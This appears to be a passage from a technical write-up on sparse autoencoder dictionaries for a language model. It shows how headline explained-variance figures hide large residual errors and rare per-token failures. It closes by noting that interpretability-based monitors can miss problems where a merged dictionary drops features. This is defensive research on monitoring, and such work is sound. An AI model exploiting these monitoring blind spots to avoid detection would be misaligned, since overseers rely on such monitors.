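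The residual, x − x̂, is the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and a single average can make it look much smaller than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but the main direction accounted for nearly all of that variance, and the SAEs left 33% of the rest unexplained. If w is the main direction's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the overall unexplained share, a factor of about 890 for Qwen. Papers that present a merged dictionary should therefore report explained variance both with and without the main direction.

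Averages also hide rare failures. If a merged dictionary reconstructed nothing on one token in 100,000, and those tokens were otherwise typical, explained variance would fall by only 0.001 percentage points. It is better to compare the merged dictionary's residual with those of its source SAEs on each token. Where a source SAE reconstructs an activation well and the merged dictionary doesn't, merging has probably removed something needed to reconstruct it. A monitor could flag such tokens for review, because the absence of a warning feature there is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.
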